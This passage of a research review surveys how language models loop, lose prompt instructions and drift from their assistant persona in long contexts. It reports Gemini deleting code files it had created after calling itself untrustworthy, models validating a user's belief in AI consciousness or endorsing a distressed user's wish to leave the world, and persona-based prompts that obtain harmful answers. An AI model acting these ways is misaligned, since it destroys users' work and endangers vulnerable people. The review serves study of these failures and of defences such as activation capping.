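| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Assistant without reasoning training | 17.9% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% |

Numerical loops were about equally common in all three types of model. Some of them may not be failures. One sample problem asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. For a model that reads each digit as a separate token, those zeros would count as a loop. Statement loops, which don't have this ambiguity, were much more common in reasoning models.

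Duan and colleagues found no significant link between loop rates and model size. This seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but the figures from Duan and colleagues largely resolve the conflict. Within families, statement loops became rarer with size, falling from 10.4 percent for Qwen3-8B to 4.3 percent for Qwen3-32B, and from 44.9 percent for the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model to 36 percent for the 32-billion-parameter version. However, differences between families were larger, and numerical loops did not decline with size. Distillation alone does not determine the rate either, since a later model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and built on Qwen3-8B had fewer statement loops than Qwen3-8B itself.

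Temperature also affects the two kinds of loop differently. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rate of statement loops from 61.4 to 3.9 percent, while its rate of numerical loops fell only from 30.6 to 14.9 percent. The commercial reasoning models in the test, all from 2025, rarely had statement loops. The rate was 0.3 percent for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

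### The meaning repeats before the words do

A statement loop can begin before the model repeats any sentence word for word. Duan and colleagues averaged the last-layer hidden states of each sentence in a trace and grouped the sentences into 200 clusters by the similarity of these averages. Shortly before exact repetition began, the model was already cycling through the same few clusters with differently worded sentences. Many of these sentences expressed doubt or announced a new attempt, and words such as "Wait" and "But" were unusually frequent.

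Once the wording also became fixed, each token's hidden state was almost identical from one cycle to the next. The hidden states therefore settle into a fixed cycle, whereas in a long run of one token they converge toward a single state.

Because the internal change comes first, software can sometimes predict a loop. Duan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish hidden states in loops from normal ones, and let $x_i$ be its score for sentence $i$. They then kept a running total of how far the scores exceeded a reference value $r$, taken from traces without loops:

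$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r)$$

An isolated high score soon fades from the total, but a series of them adds up. The software raises an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Across eight models, the software caught 64 to 76 percent of statement loops before the exact repetition started, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also raised a false alarm in 24 to 34 percent of normal traces.

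The test used roughly equal numbers of looping and normal traces, but in practice most traces are normal. If 5 percent of traces loop, only about one in eight alarms would be correct for a detector as accurate as the one for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. That might be good enough for a response that does little harm when the alarm is false, such as briefly raising the temperature, but not for ending the trace.

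### Does attention hold the loop in place?

Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to the way attention spreads over a long text. In both normal and looping text, most attention goes to the attention sinks at the start and to the latest tokens, so a plot of attention against position looks like a V. In a loop, the latest tokens are all copies of the same passage, and the attention on these copies keeps increasing. The original problem, which is near the start but after the sinks, receives little attention.

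This evidence is correlational, because a model that continues a loop for some other reason would also attend to the copies. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a causal test by removing the copies. Its software monitors the output for low variety and high confidence. When it detects a loop, it deletes the repeated passage from the stored keys and values. It keeps the first 32 tokens, plus a sparse sample of the older text and some of the recent text outside the loop.

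They tested it on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, with greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops. (This prompt set is also called LoopBench but is unrelated to the one by Duan and colleagues.) With everything stored, 93.5 to 100 percent of outputs looped until the 2,500-token limit, compared with 1.3 to 2.7 percent with the deletions. Keeping just the first and the most recent tokens, which forces attention into a V, left the rate at 97.2 to 100 percent.

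The loops therefore depend on the copies in the context. It is less clear that they depend on the V shape, because any mechanism that copies earlier text would also fail once that text is gone. The deletions also removed much besides the copies, and the software needed almost five deletions per output on average. Deleting stored text continually, without waiting for a loop, still left a loop rate of 79.8 percent, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. An output counted as a loop only if it came within 20 tokens of the limit, so a repetitive answer that ended early would have been missed. Xu, Wu and colleagues found that the outputs became much more varied, but did not report whether these outputs completed the tasks.

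### What remains of post-training inside a loop

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model produced six times as many statement loops as its base model, and the 14-billion-parameter one produced almost thirty times as many as its own. If these loops were a return to base-model behavior, the base models should have produced at least as many. Pipis and colleagues also found that reasoning models looped more than the ordinary assistant models they compared them with, even with a looser definition of a loop for the assistants. They suggest that reasoning traces teach a model to restate and backtrack, which gives it easy actions to fall back on.

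The comparison is weakened by the fact that each model wrote its own text. A base model that never writes doubts about its solution has fewer opportunities to get stuck repeating them. Nobody has yet given a base model a reasoning model's trace, cut off just before the loop, to see whether it loops too. Pipis and colleagues did something similar with a teacher and its student. In the problem about divisibility by 22, they cut the student's trace later, after it had already repeated itself several times. Even the teacher, QwQ-32B, then fell into the same loop in all five greedy continuations. A sufficiently confused context can evidently make a model loop even if the model would not have produced that context itself.

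The style of the looping text is also evidence against a simple return to base-model behavior. Loops often contain phrases such as "Wait" and "let me check", which are typical of trained reasoning. Within the loop this is weak evidence, because a model that copies a sentence also copies its style. The text before the exact repetition is stronger evidence, because the model was still writing new sentences there, and it wrote them like a reasoning model checking its work. The trained habit of checking was still active, but it no longer led to any progress.

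Models can also still stop, at least early in a loop. Duan and colleagues interrupted statement loops after three repetitions and inserted a short instruction to conclude and give the answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then closed its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 80 percent of cases, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B in 70 percent. To do so, a model must write the special marker that ends a reasoning trace, which it learned only in post-training, so in most of these cases the instruction was enough to bring back a trained behavior. The measure ignores whether the answer was correct, and a loop that has run for hundreds of copies may be harder to end.

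### Gemini's self-criticism in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini began to loop and lost its usual assistant manner in the same session, after a Reddit user had left it to build a compiler in the code editor Cursor. According to Windows Central's *Google’s Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding*, Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a bug, and its comments became increasingly extreme. At first it wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic" about its latest attempt. Later it wrote that it was going to have a stroke, and then a complete mental breakdown. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* reports that by the end of the session, Gemini had called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually "all possible and impossible universes", and then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

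The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* lists other similar reports from June to early August. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* describes a June session in which Gemini wrote that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted and then deleted the code files it had created.

On August 7, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the behavior "an annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix. Google DeepMind told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic and that updates had already addressed it, according to a statement quoted by Windows Central. In these statements, neither Kilpatrick nor Google DeepMind explained why the loops started or why they consisted of self-criticism.

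A looping bug can explain the 86 copies, but the exact repetition can't have caused the change in Gemini's tone, which happened while its sentences still varied. The list of disgraces, in which only the last words differ, resembles the circling that Duan and colleagues observed before statement loops. The most natural reading is that repeated failure first led the model to write as an increasingly distressed character, and its sentences then became so alike that a loop began. This reading rests on screenshots that users posted, since outsiders have no access to the model's probabilities or hidden states in those sessions.

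Controlled experiments support the first part of this reading. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the average rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. More than 70 percent of its eight-turn conversations reached a score of at least 5, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those with models from developers other than Google. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became increasingly self-deprecating, but it did not become incoherent as Gemma did.

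Soligo and colleagues also tested whether this distress comes from the base model. They took the first 20 tokens of frustrated responses by Gemma, before any emotion appeared, and reworded them to remove Gemma's style. Base and post-trained versions of three models then continued these openings. High frustration appeared in 6 percent of the post-trained Gemma's continuations, compared with 2 percent of its base model's. It appeared in none of the continuations by the post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Post-training had made Gemma more likely to express distress and the other two models less likely to.

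Once a text contained distress, all the models tended to continue it. Soligo and colleagues used preference training to make a calmer version of Gemma, which rarely produced frustrated text on its own. When they gave it text that was already highly distressed, 38 percent of its continuations still scored 5 or higher, about the same share as for the base model. Google has not released Gemini's base model, so they could not test whether post-training had the same effect on Gemini.

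## One instruction over two thousand tokens: how a prompt loses influence

A model can also stop following an instruction without looping. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and made it write 2,048 tokens. Just 31 percent of the outputs were entirely in French. When Xiang increased the attention from each new token to the instruction, the share rose to 94 percent.

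The instruction stayed in the context throughout, but dilution can shrink its share of attention as the text grows. To counteract this, Xiang added a bonus to the attention score of the prompt's tokens. If the context has $n$ tokens and the prompt has $P$, the bonus is

$$s\,\ln\frac{n}{P}$$

This bonus multiplies a prompt token's softmax weight by $(n/P)^s$ before rescaling. The French result used $s=0.5$, which gives a factor of 10 for a prompt of $P=20$ tokens in a context of $n=2{,}000$. With $s=1$, the bonus would exactly cancel dilution if attention were spread evenly.

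The 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model needed the bonus less. It wrote entirely in French in 84 percent of cases without a bonus and in 94 to 100 percent with one. A constant bonus of the same average size worked just as well, so the model needed more attention on the instruction, but the bonus didn't have to grow with the text.

As a side effect, the extra attention raised the share of the larger model's outputs whose second half discussed the instruction itself from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent. Much of this discussion was filler, because the test made the model keep writing after its story had ended.

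The 31 percent figure doesn't show when the smaller model stopped writing in French, and some outputs may have been partly in another language from the start. In a second test, a user writing in English kept asking the 1.5-billion-parameter model for the next chapter of a story over eight turns, with 32 conversations per condition.

| Bonus | French text in late turns | Conversations entirely in French |
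|---|---|---|
| None | 81–87% | 78% |
| Growing, weak | 90% | 84% |
| Growing, stronger | 96% | 91% |
| Constant, matched to weak | 94% | 84% |
| Constant, matched to stronger | 94% | 88% |

The first row covers all turns after the first, and the other rows cover the last three turns. Without a bonus, 90 percent of the first reply was in French. Most of the lapses in later turns were therefore of a kind that already occurred at the start, and the share of French fell by only another 3 to 9 percentage points. The gap between 78 and 91 percent is four conversations out of 32, and Xiang describes these differences as trends, not significant effects.

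### Measuring what is left of a prompt

Output in the wrong language shows that an instruction has failed, but not how much it still influences the network. To measure that influence, Xiang ran a model twice on the same human-written passage, each time after a different prompt, and compared the hidden states at each position. Because the text was identical, any difference in the hidden states must have come from the prompts. If the model had written its own text after each prompt, the hidden states would also have reflected differences between the two texts.

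The prompt pairs came from public text collections, with 100 pairs of each of four kinds: sentences that differ in one word, paraphrases, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated sentences. Xiang averaged the difference over eight passages per pair, so that only the part common to all of them counted. This part fell approximately as a power of the distance $t$ from the prompt:

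$$\text{difference}\;\propto\;t^{-\alpha}$$

Beyond the first few layers, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. At $\alpha=0.6$, moving from token 16 to token 1,024 makes the distance 64 times as large, and the remaining share of the difference is

$$64^{-0.6}\approx 0.08$$

Each time the distance doubles, about two thirds of the difference remains, so it shrinks quickly at first and slowly later. Exponents from 0.55 to 0.7 leave between 10 and 5 percent of the difference at token 1,024.

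The rate hardly depended on how different the prompts were. In the last layer of Pythia-160m, a base model with 160 million parameters, $\alpha$ was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. A larger change in the prompt produces a larger initial difference, which shrinks proportionally at about the same rate. In trained models, part of the measured decline comes from averaging over passages, because the direction of the difference depends increasingly on the passage. The actual size of the difference shrinks somewhat more slowly, with $\alpha$ between 0.52 and 0.57 in the deeper layers of Pythia-160m.

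Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured the same fading in predictions rather than hidden states. They had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, then recomputed the probability of every token as if the prompt had asked the model to rate the poem. The two sets of probabilities differed most at the beginning. On their fitted curve, the average gap fell by about half between the 10th and the 100th token.

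The test was repeated on four more models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gap shrank but remained larger than the gap between two differently worded requests for a poem. Mistral-7B-Instruct is also an assistant but behaved like the base models, so assistant training alone does not explain why the prompt's effect lasted longer in the other two. The poems were only 100 tokens long, so the test does not show what happens over thousands.

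### The direct path and the relay

A prompt can influence a late token in two ways. On the direct path, the late token attends to the prompt itself. On the relay path, it attends to an earlier token of the answer whose hidden state already contains information from the prompt. For example, the 900th word of an answer might pick up the instruction to write in French from the hidden state of the 50th word, even if it gives the instruction itself almost no attention.

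Xiang separated the two paths by splitting each attention layer's output into the part from prompt tokens and the part from later ones. In Pythia-160m before any training, relay accounted for 73 to 97 percent of the late difference from the second layer on. Relay barely faded in the deep layers, while the direct part fell with $\alpha$ close to 0.7. An untrained network therefore stays under the prompt's influence longer than a trained one. In the last layer, $\alpha$ rose from 0.36 before training to 0.66 afterward, which lowers the share of the difference left at token 1,024 from 22 percent to 6 percent.

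Early in training, between steps 128 and 512 of 143,000, relay began to fade with distance, and $\alpha$ in the last layer rose from 0.41 to 0.68. The first token received at most 0.3 percent of attention in the measured layers until step 1,000. Attention sinks formed only after that, so they cannot have started the forgetting in this model. In the fully trained network, the two paths partly cancel each other, so their separate rates no longer explain the total.

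It is not settled why training speeds up forgetting. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the deeper layers relevant recent material, which displaces the prompt. Consistent with this, the deeper layers forgot more slowly when the passage consisted of sentences in random order. For one-word changes in Pythia-1b, $\alpha$ in the last layer fell from 0.60 to 0.48. When a text changes subject, forgetting an old sentence may often be appropriate, and a network trained to predict such texts would learn to do it.

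To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang applied the attention bonus in Pythia-160m. As a control, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The table gives the increase in perplexity and the share of the last-layer difference that remains at token 1,024, calculated from the measured $\alpha$.

| Strength $s$ | Remaining, bonus on prompt | Perplexity | Remaining, bonus on later text | Perplexity |
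|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | – | 7% | – |
| 0.5 | 14% | +2.6% | 7% | +1.3% |
| 1 | 35% | +16.1% | 11% | +10.3% |

The prompt bonus preserved far more of the difference than the control did, so the effect does not come from just any disturbance to the network. Perplexity rose because the passages had nothing to do with the prompts, and attending to an irrelevant prompt makes predictions worse. Tuning the bonus separately for each attention head stopped the fading completely but raised perplexity by at least 140 percent, which makes it useless in practice.

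### What the theorem proves

Xiang also proves an upper limit on the difference $\delta$ in the last layer. For a network with $L$ layers and a prompt of at most $P$ tokens,

$$\delta(t)\le C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C$ depends on the network but not on the text. The proof adds up the paths. The direct contribution is at most proportional to $P/t$, because of dilution, and each layer after the first can pass information along by relay, which adds one logarithmic factor. Since $t$ eventually outgrows any power of its logarithm, the limit goes to zero. Two different prompts followed by the same text must therefore lead to the same next-token prediction in the end. The proof assumes that hidden states do not shrink to almost nothing before the network rescales them, which held in all the texts that Xiang checked.

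The limit is far too high to be informative at realistic lengths, because $t$ must be much larger than $P\,e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores that a token assigns. In untrained Pythia-160m, this gap is typically about 2. After training, it is 17 to 18 in the first few layers and much larger in the deep ones. Since $e^{17}$ is about 24 million, the limit would be informative for a 26-token prompt only in a text of well over 600 million tokens. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the values of $\alpha$ measured in trained models.

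The theorem also compares prompts only when the text after them is identical. In normal use, a prompt shapes the first words of the answer, and those words shape the rest. To test which features of the prompt persist this way, Xiang let models write freely and trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still identify the prompt's language with 81 percent accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84 percent for Pythia-160m, where guessing would give 50 percent. The test covered only three scenes.

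This may explain why French can last and why a lapse can be hard to reverse. As long as the answer is in French, each sentence is further evidence that the next one should be too, even when the instruction has little influence. After a few sentences in another language, the recent text favors that language instead. In Xiang's free-running Qwen outputs, 4 to 11 of the 32 runs per scene switched language, mostly to Chinese.

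A single author did all of this work on a laptop, with models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. The French tests used assistant models, while the values of $\alpha$ come from models without assistant training, so the measured rate doesn't directly explain the French results. The power law is also approximate. In the trained Qwen models, forgetting slowed in many layers toward the end of the 2,048-token range, for reasons Xiang only partly identified. Whether large assistants forget their instructions at a similar rate is an open question.

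### Instructions in the context, dispositions in the weights

An instruction in the prompt can lose influence as the context grows because attention is spread over more tokens. A trained disposition can't be diluted in this way because post-training stores it in the model's weights, and the network applies the same weights to every token.

If this is right, a character that exists only in the prompt should fade in a long conversation, and the trained assistant should reappear. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) observed this in seven assistant models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They instructed each model to play one of eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds, and asked it the same test questions at different points. Every dialogue fit well within the model's context window,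 so the software never removed the instruction.

As the dialogues went on, the characters became less recognizable, and the answers came to resemble those of the plain assistant, the same model without a character. At first, models playing a character complied with harmful requests more often than the plain assistant did, but their refusal rate later rose toward the assistant's. The number of word patterns that distinguished the character's answers from the assistant's fell by 41 percent from the beginning to the end of the dialogues. Larger models stayed in character better, but the effect remained even in the largest.

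Luz de Araujo and colleagues describe this as a return to baseline behavior, where the baseline is the post-trained assistant, not the base model. The long context weakened the instruction's influence but left the effects of post-training in place, the opposite of what the reversion explanation predicts.

Dilution is probably not the only cause. The characters faded faster when the user asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when the user asked about the character, even with length controlled for. Questions about the character lead the model to write more text in character than requests for recipes do, and that text makes it more likely to stay in character in later answers, much as text in French makes more French likely.

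A model's behavior can change even when its parameters don't, because it also depends on the input. In the dialogues about practical tasks, the quality of the answers eventually declined even for models that played no character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also found that some conversations, such as discussions of therapy and philosophy, move a model away from its trained persona. A trained disposition can therefore fail late in a text, but the failure has to come from what the context contains or from gaps in training, not from the disposition's distance from the current token.

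### Where in a response post-training makes a difference

Gaps in training could still make a disposition weaker at later positions. The best-known evidence for this is from 2024, when Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their assistant versions. At each position they computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions:

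$$D=\sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{b(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability the assistant gives to token $v$, and $b(v)$ is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. If the assistant begins a refusal with probability 0.95 and the base model does so with probability 0.05, the divergence is about 2.65, counting all other continuations as one alternative.

On harmful answers written by another model, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. The base model Llama-2-7B, which had no assistant training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the harmful test requests, but to only 2.1 percent when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal, so post-training mainly had to make it start one.

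Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to gaps in training. People who write example answers rarely begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that refuses from the first word almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets little practice in recovering from one. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that later tokens give a weaker training signal because they affect fewer of the predictions that follow. However, the network uses the same parameters at all positions, so the weaker signal does not leave a separate set of parameters for late positions undertrained.

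More recent work shows that the pattern depends on the training method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The difference made by its safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then disappeared. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and found that they diverged greatly from the base model throughout their responses to safety questions, but only a little on general ones. These results fit the idea that post-training has its largest effect where the model makes a choice, which is at the first word in a plain refusal and later with other training.

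Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems allows a closer look, because researchers can measure how much each changed token contributes to correct answers. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that the difference between base and trained models peaked at the first two tokens and stayed small afterward. They split the probability of a response into two factors, where $x$ is the problem, $c$ the opening and $y$ the rest:

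$$P(c,y\mid x)=P(c\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

Training mostly changed the first factor. When Wang and colleagues made the base model Olmo-3-7B start its answers with a period, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 percent. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75 percent.

"Okay" works because the base model learned to associate it with reasoning. The word opened 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces in a late part of the model's training data. When the researchers replaced it with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model, starting with "Chicken" also produced reasoning, and accuracy with that opening rose from 2.4 to 37.2 percent. Inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph of an answer gave about 70 percent accuracy. Inserting it at the third to sixth gave only 23 to 30 percent, which was worse than leaving it out, so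 a cue that helps at the start of an answer may not help later.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a larger role for later tokens. They had Qwen3-4B-Base solve 120 competition problems and, wherever its most likely token differed from the trained model's, used the trained model's token instead.

| Who chooses the tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
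| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token at every disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The opening word recovered about a third of the improvement, and the later substitutions added more than half. The models disagreed at only about 4 percent of positions, but that is roughly 250 tokens in an average response of 6,217. An average close to zero late in a response can therefore hide many token choices that matter. *Sparse but Critical* likewise found large differences scattered through individual responses. Wang and colleagues used other models and allowed much longer responses, so it is unclear why the opening alone had a larger effect in their tests.

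A small difference late in a response can also mean that a disposition is inactive rather than missing. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (*Any-Depth Alignment*, 2025) inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, and most of the models they tested began to refuse again, even hundreds of tokens into the text.

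## Long conversations in which the model leaves its assistant persona

A chat model can also leave its usual character over a long conversation while its text stays fluent and never repeats. An early explanation was that the model's attention to its instructions weakens as the conversation continues. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama-2-70B-chat talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had a different system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of its context, such as "reply only in French". In each round, the researchers also asked one copy a test question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed the instruction.

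Over 200 conversations, the average score fell within the eight rounds, and the tested copy also began to follow its partner's instruction. Li and colleagues then looked at one attention head in the smaller Llama-2-7B. The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If attention had spread evenly over the growing text, the share would have declined smoothly, whoever was writing. They presented fading attention only as a hypothesis about the cause of the drift, since they had shown only that the two occurred together.

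The test concerned an instruction in the prompt, so it can't directly explain why a model would leave the assistant character, which is trained into the weights.

### Finding the assistant among 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu, Jack Gallagher and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that shows how assistant-like its current persona is. They used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off.

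They began with 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model removed the responses that were not in character. For each role, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all remaining response tokens to get one vector. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers, without a role. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

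$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

To place a new response on the axis, they average its hidden states into a vector $h$ and compute the projection

$$\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This number is high when the hidden states resemble those of the ordinary assistant and low when they resemble those of the model playing a role. It leaves out everything in other directions, including most information about topic and grammar.

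A separate analysis supports this reading. Lu and colleagues identified the direction in which the role vectors differed most. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay toward one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants toward the other. The ordinary assistant was almost at the evaluators' end. The order of the roles was very similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92.

Changing the activations along the axis also changed behavior. With a system prompt that gave it the role of an economist, Qwen normally answered a question about its origins by naming its developer, Alibaba. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made models write mystical or theatrical prose.

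A low projection means that the model has moved toward other characters it can play, not that it has become its base model again. In Gemma's base model, the main directions of variation between characters were nearly identical to those in the assistant version. When Lu and colleagues pushed the base versions of Gemma and Llama toward the assistant end of the axis, these models increasingly described themselves in terms that suited therapists or consultants. The base models could therefore already represent both ends of the axis, and post-training places the model near the assistant end.

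### Therapy and philosophy, but not code

To see when models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they produced 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated the experiment with three models as the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) so that the result would not depend on one model's habits.

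All three tested models drifted slightly during coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's normal range. They moved much further away in conversations about therapy and philosophy. The models had no system prompt, so the drift can't be explained by the growing text diluting one. The number of turns was also similar across domains, so the topic must account for most of the difference between them.

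Lu and colleagues then tried to predict a reply's position on the axis from the user message just before it. The message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just said, rather than on where the model was before.

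Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept models close to the assistant end. Four kinds of message moved them away:

- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- demanding an account of what its experience feels like
- asking for text in a specific authorial voice
- disclosing emotional distress

A user's latest message also depends on the conversation so far, so earlier turns can influence the model's reply through that message, even though each reply depends mostly on the message before it. For example, if the model responds to a lonely user with intimacy, the user may write something more intimate, and both can become more intimate as the conversation continues.

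The movement is reversible. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play a broker of illegal inside information, and its projection dropped at once. After several practical questions, including one about how a hobby trader should do research, the projection returned to the normal range. When Qwen was then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated attempts, although it had answered the earlier unethical questions every time.

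Practical requests pull models toward the assistant persona, which may also be why the characters that Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned to models faded faster in conversations about everyday tasks. Those conversations were far longer than the ones in which Lu and colleagues saw models drift away from the assistant persona, yet the models moved toward it.

### Harmful answers, and a floor under the activations

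A model that leaves the assistant character is more likely to give harmful answers, but it doesn't always do so. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The farther the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the larger the share of harmful answers that followed tended to be. The correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The character also matters, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

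To keep models near that end, the researchers set a minimum for the projection, a method they call activation capping. If $v$ has length 1 and the minimum is $\tau$, the network changes a hidden state as follows:

$$h\leftarrow h+\max(\tau-h\cdot v,\;0)\,v$$

If the minimum is 10, the method moves a hidden state with a projection of 7 by 3 units in the direction of the assistant and leaves one with a projection of 12 unchanged. It therefore has no effect while the model is behaving as the assistant. Lu and colleagues set the minimum close to the assistant's average projection and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

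They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers in Qwen and Llama by nearly 60 percent. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. However, the researchers chose the layers and the minimum using these same measures, so the trade-off may be somewhat less favorable on new material.

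These prompts are direct attacks and do not test gradual drift. The evidence on gradual drift consists of individual conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real." In another, Llama endorsed an emotionally distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen gave more measured answers and Llama recognized the signs of a crisis. The replays show that moving the activations changes the behavior, but a real user would have responded differently to the new answers.

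### Real sessions against filler of the same length

The coding conversations in *The Assistant Axis* had at most 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested much longer ones, using 57 sessions donated by users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At several points in each session, the researchers copied the context, asked the model a short unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure.

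One model said it had no favorite programming language when asked after filler text, but chose Python when asked after a real session. A judge model scored how assistant-like such answers were on a scale from 0 to 3. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real text than after the filler. The filler and the real text were equally long, so length can't explain the gap.

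The gap also didn't grow during a session. Across all 57 sessions, it was already there a tenth of the way in and then shrank slightly. The main tests used a fixed amount of recent text, which could have hidden an effect of length, but tests with the full text showed the same pattern. Coding software often replaces old text with a summary when the context gets too long. Across 169 such replacements, the average gap changed by only 0.03 points.

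This seems to conflict with the slight drift Lu and colleagues found in coding, but they measured replies to coding requests, which themselves keep a model in its assistant role, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about the model's preferences and experiences. Ding and colleagues' measure also concerns tone, and a model that names a favorite language may be less reserved than its developer intended without being less safe.

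The size of the effect is also uncertain, since five judge models disagreed about whether the average gap across all sessions was positive. Differences between the tested models were more consistent. In September 2026 they were large, with a gap of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6. In the comparison of 23 models, every model read a session that Claude had written, so part of the shift may be imitation of Claude's tone.

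### Drift that levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested whether drift keeps accumulating in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a text as exactly three formal bullet points while the user increasingly asked for a conversational style. In another, the model played a customer with a fixed goal. At each turn $t$, they measured the KL divergence $D_t$ between the model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on task.

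The divergence fluctuated around a level that differed between models and did not keep rising over eight to ten turns. To estimate this level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t+\text{noise},\qquad D^*=-\frac{a}{b}$$

When $b$ is negative, values tend to move toward $D^*$, the level at which the expected change is zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, $D^*$ was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal during the conversation.

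They interpret a negative $b$ as a force that pulls the model back, but random fluctuation around a constant also produces a negative slope, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. The lack of an upward trend is better evidence, although ten turns are too few to rule out slow drift. The divergence also includes any difference from GPT-4.1 that existed from the first turn.

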